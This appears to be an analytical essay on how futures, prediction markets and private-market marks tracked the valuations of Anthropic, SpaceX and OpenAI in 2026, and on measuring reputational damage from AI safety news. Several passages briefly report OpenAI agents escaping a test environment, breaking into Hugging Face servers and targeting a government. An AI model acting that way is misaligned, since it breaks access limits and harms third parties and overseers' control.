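On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by midday news stories gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, and that the company's filing supported every figure.

The reports counted different shares. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the listing, which gives a valuation of $916 billion to $1.02 trillion. The higher valuations are "fully diluted", so they also include employee options and other rights that could become shares. Dividing $1.405 trillion by $78 gives a fully diluted count of about 18.0 billion shares.

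| Price per share | Value on 13.1 billion outstanding shares | Value on 18.0 billion potential shares |
|---|---|---|
| $74 (middle of the proposed range) | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| $83 (offer) | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.46 trillion | $2.01 trillion |

Valuations based on the two share counts can appear side by side. *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks* (Mawson, 2026) gives the company's market value as $1.27 trillion after the first close and also quotes a Morningstar analyst's valuation of about $1.7 trillion. The analyst's figure is a third higher because it uses the larger share count. He valued Anthropic at $92 a share, 5% below the market price.

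Headline valuations of private companies include options, so the fully diluted value is the closer match. It slightly overstates what the company is worth, because employees usually have to pay to turn options into shares. The share count also changes over time. Anthropic's May funding round, at $965 billion and $58.90 a share, implies 16.4 billion shares. The listing added new shares, so dividing an older valuation by 18.0 billion would understate the earlier share price.

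Comparing prices per share avoids most of these problems. A percentage fall is also the same whichever share count is used, but the dollar loss differs. At the offer price, a 5% reputational loss would be about $54 billion on the outstanding shares and $75 billion on all potential shares.

### Choosing a benchmark

A listing produces several prices within a day. Banks set the offer price the evening before trading starts, after asking large investors how many shares they would buy. They usually set it below the price they expect in the market, which gives those investors a quick profit and makes a first-day fall less likely. SpaceX's shares closed 19.2% above the offer price on their first day and Anthropic's closed 17.1% above, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, interviewed in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026). Each company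 could have raised about $14 billion more by selling the same shares at the closing price.

The banks had little reason to push for that money. Anthropic's banks earned 0.676% of the amount raised, so another $14 billion would have brought them about $95 million in total, whereas their clients, who received the cheap shares, made the $14 billion.

An accurate proxy should therefore be above the offer price. An observer who used the offer price as the benchmark would have judged the best forecasts too high.

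At some listings, the first trade is too high because investors who received no shares in the offer rush to buy, while lock-up agreements stop many existing holders from selling. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed 13% lower. SpaceX's opened at $150 and closed 7% higher, so the first trade can also be too low.

The price two weeks later has had time to settle, but it also reflects two weeks of news. Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed at $81.91 on 24 November amid a broader fall in technology shares, while investors were also watching its founders' sale of nearly $2 billion of stock. By 3 December the share had risen to about $121, a figure calculated from the next morning's price and its percentage change from the previous close, as given in the Chinese newspaper report *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*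 (每日经济新闻, 2026). A proxy reading of $97 from before the listing would have looked 18% too high on 24 November and 20% too low on 3 December.

The first closing price is probably the best benchmark, because by then many buyers and sellers have traded for several hours and little unrelated news has arrived. It's still only a market price, which may differ from what the company is worth. Even with full accounts, Morningstar's analysts thought Anthropic could be worth anything from $25 to $188 a share, depending on how quickly businesses adopted its models. But an event study measures changes in the market price, so a proxy has to match that price.

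SpaceX's first-day closing price is less reliable than Anthropic's. Few SpaceX shares were free to trade, and Gupta and Polson argue that a real test of the company's value has to wait until the lock-up ends in December. Ritter told Tully that Anthropic was unusual in having many shares with no lock-up, so holders with doubts could sell on the first day.

### SpaceX

The table compares each SpaceX reading with the prices after listing. The futures prices come from Gupta and Polson, who put the May price above $220. SpaceX's share count rose by about 10% in early June, so if traders in May were valuing the whole company, a May price of $220 corresponds to about $200 on the new count.

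| Last readings | Price per share | Against the offer ($135) | Against the first trade ($150) | Against the first close ($160.95) | Against the price two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures, May high | Above $200 | +48% | +33% | +24% | |
| Futures, early June | About $180 | +33% | +20% | +12% | |
| Futures, 12 June | About $176 | +30% | +17% | +9% | |
| Prediction market | 98% chance of more than $92 | | | | |
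| Secondary quotes | | | | | |
| Fund marks | | | | | |

The prediction market row refers to the Polymarket contract on a value above $1.2 trillion. Its forecast was correct, but the threshold was so far below the likely price that the result is only a weak test of the market's accuracy.

Gupta and Polson rate the futures more highly than this table suggests they should. They compare the early June price of $180 with SpaceX's close of $185 on 18 June, a difference of only 3%, and write that the contract "was right". The difference is larger on other dates. The $180 price was $19 above SpaceX's first close, $160.95 on 12 June, and $46 below its high of $225.64 on 16 June. When the share price moves that much within a week, almost any forecast will be close to it on some day.

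The case for the futures is stronger when they are compared with the offer price. The future was $45 above the offer, and the shares closed their first day $26 above it. The futures price correctly indicated that the banks had set the offer low, but it overstated by how much.

The early June reading of $180 may be closer to the first close than it looks. If it predates the change in share count, and traders hadn't anticipated the change, it corresponds to about $163 on the new count, only 1% above the close. The listing-day price of about $176 is less ambiguous because everyone knew the new count by then. However, Gupta and Polson don't say whether it was recorded before or after the first trade, and a price recorded after trading began would hardly count as a forecast.

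### Anthropic

There are many more price readings for Anthropic. The last secondary-market prices came from Caplight, which valued the company at about $1.4 trillion in early September, or $85 a share using the share count from the May round. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) put the figure at $1.2 trillion in July, or $73 a share, and noted that almost nobody was willing to sell at that price.

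EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026) reports that a futures contract on Hyperliquid stood at $98 on 10 November, the day Anthropic published its offer range of $70 to $78. Another contract, run by the exchange MNX, tracked the value of the whole company. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* shows it at $1.739 trillion on the afternoon of 18 November, a few hours before the banks set the offer price. That is $97 a share on 18.0 billion shares.

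Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* divided possible valuations into bands. Before the listing, traders put the chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion at 66%, and between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion at 18%. Using the midpoint of each band, the average is about $1.69 trillion, or $94 a share if the contracts count all potential shares.

| Last readings | Price per share | Against the offer ($83) | Against the first trade ($111.50) | Against the first close ($97.17) | Against 3 December (about $121) |
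|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee tender, closed about 1 April | About $21 | −74% | −81% | −78% | −82% |
| Funding round, May, and ClearBridge's mark, 30 September | $58.90 | −29% | −47% | −39% | −51% |
| Caplight, early September | About $85 | +3% | −23% | −12% | −29% |
| Tema's mark, 30 September | $85.10 | +3% | −24% | −12% | −30% |
| T. Rowe Price's mark, 30 October | $91.65 | +10% | −18% | −6% | −24% |
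| Fidelity's mark, by early November | About $82 | −1% | −26% | −16% | −32% |
| Futures on Hyperliquid, 10 November | $98 | +18% | −12% | +1% | −19% |
| MNX futures, 18 November | About $97 | +16% | −13% | −1% | −20% |
| Polymarket, before the listing | About $94 | +13% | −16% | −3% | −22% |
| Futures just before the first trade | $110.48 | +33% | −1% | +14% | −9% |

The tender price is calculated as if Anthropic had as many shares then as in May. The exact share count makes little difference because the tender price is so far from the first closing price.

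Fidelity's mark was closest to the offer price, the future at $110.48 was closest to the first trade, and the MNX future at about $97 was closest to the first close. A seller of any of these data could therefore choose a benchmark that made its own number look accurate.

The older readings were further off, as we'd expect for a company whose value was rising quickly, so it's hard to tell how much of a proxy's error came from its age. T. Rowe's mark was 6% below the first close and the future of 10 November was 1% above it, but the mark was seven trading days older. At a daily volatility of 4%, the standard deviation over seven days is 10.6%, so the 7% gap between the two readings could easily be a real change in value and doesn't show that the future was more accurate.

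Age can't fully explain how far the proxies were from the first close, though. Caplight's price was weeks older than ClearBridge's mark but much closer to that close. ClearBridge's mark still repeated the price of the May round.

The prediction market was accurate on only one reading of its rules. A value of $1.5 trillion requires a share price of about $83 if the contract counts all potential shares, but nearly $115 if it counts only outstanding ones. The first close, $97.17, was between the two. On the morning of the listing, *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (Duprey, 2026) attributed a sudden drop in the odds to a detail of the share count. Traders had probably realised that the narrower count applied. The banks had just priced the offer above its range, so it would have been a mistake to read the drop as bad news about Anthropic.

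Trading on Polymarket was also thin and expensive. Only $319,365 had changed hands across all the bands. Buying one contract on every band would have cost about $1.12, for a payout of at most $1.

### How much of the match was luck

The future's price on 10 November was within 1% of Anthropic's first close nine days later. It was probably a good estimate, but the last few percentage points of its accuracy were chance, because Anthropic's value kept changing until the listing. With a standard deviation of 10.6% for that change, even a perfect price on 10 November would have been within 1% of the first close only about 7% of the time.

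A much simpler forecast did nearly as well as the futures once the offer price was known. SpaceX had risen 19.2% on its first day, and adding 19.2% to Anthropic's offer of $83 gives $99, less than 2% above the first close. The futures had a larger advantage on 10 November, when investors knew only the proposed range. Adding 19.2% to the midpoint of that range gives $88, 9% below the first close. The futures traders had correctly guessed that demand would push the offer above the range.

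The futures price of $110.48 just before trading began is weaker evidence, even though it was within 1% of the first trade. Nasdaq publishes an indicated opening price while it collects orders for a new share's first trade. Futures traders could copy that price, and they also copied its error, since the contract was 14% above Anthropic's closing price a few hours later.

### Days before a listing and months before

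In the final days before each listing, traders in SpaceX and Anthropic futures had a prospectus with detailed accounts, a price range from the banks and a date on which a public price would test their estimates. Traders in OpenAI contracts have none of these. If a trader thinks a contract is 10% too high and the company lists in nine days, selling it is attractive because the gap should close soon. If the listing may be a year away or never happen, the same trade could tie up margin for months, and the price could rise further first.

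Trading volume also differed. EconoTimes reports about $250 million of trading in two Anthropic contracts over 24 hours on 10 November. In June, OpenAI's contracts on 11 exchanges had traded $12.3 million in a day, about a twentieth as much.

The longer-range evidence is thin and not very encouraging. In May, SpaceX's futures were at least 24% above the shares' first close in June, after adjusting for the share count. Either the May price was wrong, or it was right and SpaceX then lost value. Nobody can tell which, because there was no public share price in May.

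Professional opinion was no steadier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes talk of Anthropic's valuation sliding from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then $1 trillion before the company filed its range. With 18.0 billion shares, the $2 trillion figure works out to $111 a share. That was far above the offer price, and the forecast looked foolish on 18 November, but $111 was almost exactly the price of the first trade and below the price on 3 December.

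Two listings are also a small sample, and both happened when demand for AI shares was strong enough to raise record sums. They can't show how futures behave before a listing that few investors want.

### The right price and the right reaction

When measuring reputational loss, a proxy's change after news matters more than its level. Suppose a scandal on 11 November had cut Anthropic's value by 3%. A futures price that reflected the loss would have fallen from $98 to about $95, while one that didn't would have stayed at $98. The first close of $97.17 was within 3% of both, so comparing it with the futures price couldn't have shown whether the futures price reflected the loss.

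More listings would help very slowly. If each comparison has a standard deviation of 10.6%, detecting a consistent 3% error would take

listings needed = (2.8 × 10.6 ÷ 3)² ≈ 98

and each of those companies would need to have had a scandal in the nine days before its listing.

A constant premium doesn't distort percentage changes, so SpaceX's futures could have been priced 12% too high and still have shown a 3% loss correctly. Neither listing showed whether the premium stays constant when there is bad news.

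Even with a public price, an observer would have missed most scandals in the first weeks after Anthropic's listing because the shares were so volatile. They rose 48% in the six trading days from 24 November to 3 December, including 8.3% on the last day, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). At a daily volatility of 4%, that would be a movement of about four standard deviations, so 4% is clearly too low for those weeks. At 8%, the smallest detectable fall over three days would be about 32%, calculated in logarithms.

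A direct test would compare a proxy with a public share price in the minutes and hours after company-specific news, but that isn't possible with these contracts. Before the listing there is no public price, and afterwards, as Gupta and Polson explain, the contract switches to following the listed share. Any reaction to news within seconds would then only reflect the share's own reaction.

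## Reading the proxies around safety news in 2026

Safety news about Anthropic and OpenAI came in two bursts in 2026. In late February, Anthropic revised its safety policy and was in dispute with the US Defense Department, while OpenAI took on a defence contract of its own. In October, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. Neither company had a public share price at either time.

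### February to April: a safety policy and two defence disputes

The February events could have pushed the companies' reputations in different directions. A looser safety policy might weaken trust in Anthropic among customers who had chosen it for its caution. Holding out against the Defense Department might strengthen that trust but reduce government revenue. OpenAI's contract brought in business but might have put off some users. The events came so close together that their effects would have been hard to separate even with a daily share price.

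| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Funding round at $380 billion | – |
| Late February | Revised safety policy; dispute with the Defense Department | Defence contract; funding round priced at $730 billion before new money |
| 31 March | – | Round announced at $852 billion, same share price |
| About 1 April | Tender closes at $350 billion; $2 billion of buyers' cash waiting | $765 billion, with $600 million of shares unsold |
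| 15 April | Offers above $800 billion | – |
| 23 April | About $1 trillion on secondary platforms | About $880 billion on secondary platforms |

Only two of these prices can be compared before and after the news using the same source, and neither changed. Anthropic's employees sold shares at the valuation the company had planned in early February, and OpenAI's investors paid the same share price in late March as in late February. The parties had set both prices in advance, so the lack of change is not evidence of how anyone reacted to the news.

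The other comparisons mix funding-round valuations with platform prices. Anthropic's valuation rose 163% between its funding round and the platform price of 23 April. OpenAI's rose 3% from its March round to the same date, so subtracting the rival's rise from Anthropic's makes little difference. Someone with only these numbers might conclude that investors had rewarded Anthropic for loosening its policy.

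Revenue is a much better explanation. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew faster than its valuation, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April. Investors paid about 42 times revenue in February, using the December figure, and at most 33 times in April. An observer who expected a reputational loss could mistake this 21% fall for one. But the February investors presumably knew how much revenue had grown since December. If it had already reached $12 billion, they paid about 32 times revenue, and the multiple then rose by 5%. Whether the multiple rose or fell therefore depends on what revenue was in the week of the February investment.

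Scarcity probably contributed as well. With so few Anthropic shares for sale, the policy change might have worried most investors without affecting any trade.

The interval from 12 February to 23 April, about 48 trading days, is also too long to reveal a small loss. At a daily volatility of 4%, the smallest detectable fall is 54%, calculated in logarithms and ignoring any error in the prices. The rise was too large to be ordinary movement, but it could easily have hidden a loss of 5% or 10% from damaged trust.

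OpenAI's unsold shares look more like a reaction, since they appeared about a month after the defence contract. But when Dave McClure told Business Insider why demand was weak in the spring, he mentioned neither the contract nor safety. He was only one buyer, speaking from memory in July, but he had no obvious reason to leave safety out of a list that was already unflattering.

In the same week, that of 27 February, a widely shared thought experiment about AI's economic effects sent listed shares sliding, according to *AI Stock Market Volatility Is a Structural Problem, Not a Blip* (2026), a short summary of reporting by Wired. If a broker's quote for either developer had dropped that week, the thought experiment would have been as good an explanation as the defence dispute.

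Comparing the two developers with each other doesn't solve this, because the news affected both. Suppose some customers left OpenAI for Anthropic over the contract, and their move cut OpenAI's value by 2% and raised Anthropic's by 2%. Subtracting Anthropic's change from OpenAI's would give a 4% loss at OpenAI, twice the true figure. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), written for lawyers who have to estimate such losses in court, gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel lifting the shares of its competitor AMD. An industry index that includes AMD is then a poor measure of how Intel's shares would have moved without the news.

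### October and November: dismissals at OpenAI and METR's report

News of the dismissals was public by 1 October, when *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's account. The Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), is dated 9 October, so an event study that used this more obvious date would place the event at least eight days late. Even 1 October may be too late, because a post quoted in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information With* (2026) notes that the three departures had already surfaced on X.

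On 1 October investors learned that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. By 9 October the researchers had answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan reported that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. OpenAI replied that the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Because different information came out on the two dates, an observer should measure both and add the results, as Karpoff and colleagues did with successive announcements of a fraud.

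Investors may not have seen the news as bad. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A shareholder might approve of a company that protects such secrets. But Congressman Greg Casar wrote that it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. If half the investors raised their valuations by 2% and half lowered them by 2%, the average would not change, even though the dismissals had affected every investor's opinion of the company.

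The dismissals also competed with a lot of other news.

| Date in 2026 | Safety news about OpenAI | Other news and readings |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 October | Dismissals become public; OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaving AI agents | Federal Trade Commission investigation and California subpoena |
| 8 October | – | AI shares fall on a report of lower OpenAI revenue |
| 9 October | Researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply | – |
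| Mid-October | – | Anthropic futures fall 8.8% in two sessions |
| 22 October | METR's report on agent monitoring | OpenAI has cut the price of its funding round to $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | – | Investors pay about $11 billion at that price |

Even the first entry contains several events. Nolan notes that one group of OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. The investigations could lead to fines, which are a direct cost. In the same week, according to Tech Times UK, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large technology companies agreed to a voluntary safety pledge after talks with President Trump. Shen's measure of AI news peaked partly because of such commitments, which Shen interprets as a sign of clearer policy. The pledge might therefore have helped the whole sector at the same time as the dismissals hurt one company.

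The price cut was almost certainly under way before METR published its report, because investors had to object and negotiate before anyone could report a lower price. The two appear on the same date, however, so a chart would make one look like the cause of the other. The dismissals came early enough to have influenced the talks, as did the revenue correction, which OpenAI had given its investors in September. Stock market investors apparently learned of the correction later. Deutscher attributes the $50 billion figure to an October report in the Financial Times and links to a story of 8 October about AI shares falling in response. The correction therefore has one event date for the funding round and another for listed shares and futures.

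We can learn little from the round, as a rough subtraction shows. The only dated figure for a close rival is the 8.8% fall in Anthropic's futures, which covers only two sessions of the period but is enough for an illustration.

| Reported starting valuation | Change to $1.25 trillion | After subtracting Anthropic's fall |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | +4% | +13% |
| $1.4 trillion | −11% | −2% |
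| $1.5 trillion | −17% | −8% |

OpenAI gained 13% or lost 8% relative to its rival, depending on which newspaper had the correct starting figure, and all three figures were only asking prices. Sentiment towards Anthropic had cooled too. Deutscher reports that several of Anthropic's investors doubted it could list at $1.5 trillion, and that one suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic had not recently fired three safety researchers, so the investors who haggled with OpenAI may have become less willing to pay high prices for AI companies in general.

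Fund marks will not help much either. A fund whose quarter ended on 30 September valued its OpenAI shares one day before the Journal's story, but the change to its next public mark, for 31 December, will also reflect METR's report, the funding round and everything else that happened in the quarter. If the fund's valuation committee uses the new round's price, the mark will rise.

### OpenAI's futures on the days that matter

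Futures are the only proxy for OpenAI that could show a reaction within hours. But Sharpe AI's median price dates from July at the latest, and EconoTimes' November snapshot gives no price, so neither shows how prices moved on 1, 9 or 22 October. Open interest was 12% higher in November than in July, so traders had not abandoned the contracts. Because every contract has both a buyer and a seller, the total doesn't show which side was more eager.

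An analyst could test this properly with the exchanges' trading records. The analyst would find the minute the news first appeared, counting any earlier post on X, and compare the OpenAI price just before it with the price an hour later. Subtracting the change in an Anthropic contract on the same exchange over the same hour would remove movements in cryptocurrency markets and in AI generally, as well as the effect of the federal investigation, which covered both companies. A second reading a day later would show whether forced selling had exaggerated the first.

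Under the assumptions used earlier for futures, the smallest detectable fall over one hour is about 2.3%. If the two contracts are equally volatile and their hourly changes have a correlation of 0.7, subtracting one contract's change from the other's lowers this threshold to about 1.8%. Adding up the hours after the 1, 9 and 22 October news raises the threshold for the total to about 3.1%, because the total includes three hours of noise. A combined loss of 5% should be detectable if traders understood the news within an hour each time.

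The analyst should run the same calculation for the revenue report, because investors cared about that bad news. If OpenAI's futures fell after the revenue report but stayed level after the dismissals, the dismissals probably mattered less to traders. If the futures did not move after either, the contract was too thinly traded or too slow to react to be useful.

### What studies of listed companies have found

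Researchers have begun to use public share prices to test how investors react. The closest study is Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), *The Social Risks of Generative AI*. They ranked US-listed companies by ESG score, a rating of environmental, social and governance practices, which they used to measure how well each company manages risks such as data breaches. Around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9% over about two weeks, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%.

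ChatGPT's release was mainly news about what AI could do, so Ceccarelli and Wang repeated the test on Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which they treat as a shock to confidence in AI governance and safety. Over three trading days, companies with ESG scores one standard deviation higher had abnormal returns 0.47 percentage points higher. The worst-rated fifth of companies did 0.81 points worse than the middle fifth, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The link between ratings and returns was stronger among companies highly exposed to AI.

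This suggests that investors connect AI safety news with companies' value, but the study can't show how such news affects an AI developer's value. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to separate the risks of using AI from the profits of building it. They also compared well-rated users of AI with badly rated ones, so a loss that hit all of them equally would not appear in the estimate. After Altman's dismissal, OpenAI employees threatened a mass resignation, so companies that depended on OpenAI's models had reason to worry about their supplier, whatever they thought about safety.

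Ceccarelli and Wang argue, contrary to Shen, that the risk of AI failures at one company can affect the return investors demand. In their model, investors dislike the chance of a sudden large loss at a single company, so they pay less for its shares. As evidence, they report that options protecting against large falls became relatively more expensive for badly rated companies after ChatGPT's release, while analysts' earnings forecasts did not change with the ratings. If they are right, a safety scandal could lower a developer's value before anyone expects it to lose customers.

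At the other extreme, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at five US firms. With only five firms, a 90% fall at one would account for 18 of those 21 points. The effect on the rest of the industry was only −0.13% over three days.

In a larger sample of ordinary cyber incidents from 2012 to 2022, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues found no statistically significant market-wide abnormal returns, in contrast to Block's average fall of about 3%. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, they allowed for wider swings in share prices around an incident, and for market shocks shared by companies hit at the same time. Ignoring either can make a chance fall look significant. Cyber incidents are only a rough comparison for broken safety promises, but if hundreds of public share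 prices can leave the average effect in doubt, one private company's proxies won't establish it.

Capability news has a clearer effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how closely each share price followed growth in the use of AI models. Around releases by frontier developers, the shares that followed it most closely beat those that followed it least by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjustment for other influences on returns. Researchers can therefore detect the effect of AI news on listed share prices within a week if they average over many companies and releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) reports exploratory event studies of announcements about what AI agents can do.

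A much larger test of safety news may soon be possible. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 reported AI incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the regulatory filings of the listed companies involved. It examined disclosures, not share prices, but suggests linking the incidents to stock returns. If the companies' daily volatility were 2% and the incidents were independent, a test using all 1,901 could detect an average one-day fall as small as 0.13%.

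Allmendinger and colleagues date incidents by when the harm began or when a database recorded it, but an event study needs the date investors found out, so a share-price reaction would be harder to detect. It would also be harder to detect because five companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 76% of the matched incidents, and a single AI failure may be trivial for a company of that size. The sample excludes private developers, even though OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet.

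### Four explanations for no visible reaction

If someone obtained the October futures prices and found no change after the dismissals, there would be at least four possible explanations. The table gives an invented example of each, in percentages of the company's value.

| Explanation | Damage from lost trust | Extra profit expected from looser safety | Damage already in the price | True change on the day |
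|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors expect no cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The proxy cannot detect the loss | −5% | 0 | 0 | −5% |
| Investors had already allowed for it | −5% | 0 | −4% | −1% |
| Expected profit offsets it | −5% | +5% | 0 | 0 |

Analysts should check the second explanation first because it is the easiest to check. They can calculate the smallest detectable fall and see how the proxy reacted to other important news. Anthropic's tender fails this test because its price did not reflect even the jump in the company's revenue. If a proxy responds promptly to revenue reports and executive departures, a lack of response to safety news deserves some weight.

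To show that investors expect no cost, an analyst needs many precise results close to zero. With hourly futures prices and a daily volatility of 4%, about 21 separate pieces of safety news would be enough to detect an average fall of 0.5%. Investors may also care about some failures and not others. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, for example by damaging the supply of reliable news. US companies have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If these disclosures reflect what investors care about, share prices should fall after system failures and barely move after wider social harms.

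Expected news has a smaller effect because investors have already allowed for part of the loss. If they thought a damaging dispute over safety was 80% likely and would cost 5% of OpenAI's value, they had already taken off 4%. The news removes the remaining 1%:

fall on the day = (1 − probability investors gave the event) × loss if it happens

OpenAI's investors had plenty of warning. In July the company revealed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. On 11 September, Tech Times UK recounts, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". If investors had already priced in the loss, OpenAI's futures should have fallen around some of those dates. The absence of any such fall would weaken this explanation,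 though an hourly test could miss a gradual change in opinion.

Another test compares news that investors had been warned about with news that surprised them. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. OpenAI files no annual report, so an analyst would have to use press coverage to infer what investors expected. Anthropic's listing documents should make the comparison easier for its future incidents.

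Separating lost trust from expected profit requires evidence from outside the financial markets. If the two are offsetting each other in the price, some customers should leave, negotiate discounts or ask for stronger guarantees, while the company releases products sooner or spends less on testing. If the price stays level and none of this happens, investor indifference is a better explanation. Contract renewals are probably the best evidence, because a customer who has lost trust has a reason to act on it then. Private developers rarely publish renewal figures, but a listed one may report enough about its revenue for outsiders to estimate them.

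Comparing different kinds of safety news would also help. Dropping a costly safety commitment can both damage trust and raise expected profit, while an accident that brings the company no savings can damage trust but can't raise expected profit. If a developer's value fell after accidents but stayed level after it dropped commitments of similar importance, the likely reason would be that higher expected profit had offset the loss of trust. The dismissals are harder to classify, since investors might expect fewer internal objections to new releases or just the loss of three skilled employees.

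### Why a rise would not show that trust survived

The same offset can produce a rise. Suppose a developer worth $850 billion abandons a slow safety test. Investors expect earlier product releases to add $40 billion to its value and lost trust to remove $25 billion. The valuation rises by $15 billion, or 1.8%, and a newspaper could reasonably report that investors welcomed the decision. The reputational loss is still $25 billion:

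reputational effect = total change − expected extra profit + direct costs

With no direct costs, the reputational effect is 15 − 40 = −$25 billion. The analyst can observe only the $15 billion and has to estimate the $40 billion of extra profit. If the analyst estimated that profit at $10 billion instead, the reputational effect would appear to be a gain of $5 billion. Fines and legal costs are easier to estimate because courts and companies eventually publish them, whereas nobody publishes the profit a company made by skipping a test.

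OpenAI's defence contract and Anthropic's policy revision could both affect the company's value in ways unrelated to reputation. A contract brings in revenue, and a looser policy may let a developer release a model that it would otherwise have delayed. Anthropic's valuation then more than doubled for reasons that had little to do with the contract or the revision. An investor who thought the revision had cut Anthropic's value by 10% would still have seen the price rise.

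A rise in share price may also result from the reputational loss. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $100 in a year and demand a return of 10%, so they pay $90.91. A scandal makes the company look riskier, so they now demand 15%, though their forecast stays the same. The price drops to $86.96, a loss of 4.3%. If the forecast proves right, the share gains 15% over the next year. Someone who first checks the price a week after the scandal would record only the gain.

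Among companies with high exposure to AI, the worst-rated fifth saw their shares fall after ChatGPT's release. Ceccarelli and Wang found that these shares then earned a cumulative 55% more than those of the best-rated fifth from January 2023 to December 2024. Among companies with low exposure, the gap was about 16%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret the difference as the reward investors demanded for holding shares that an AI failure might hurt. However, their high-exposure group contained only 211 companies, and investors may instead have marked the worst-rated shares down too far in 2022 and corrected the mistake later. Under either explanation, the later rise would not show that weak safeguards had cost the companies nothing.
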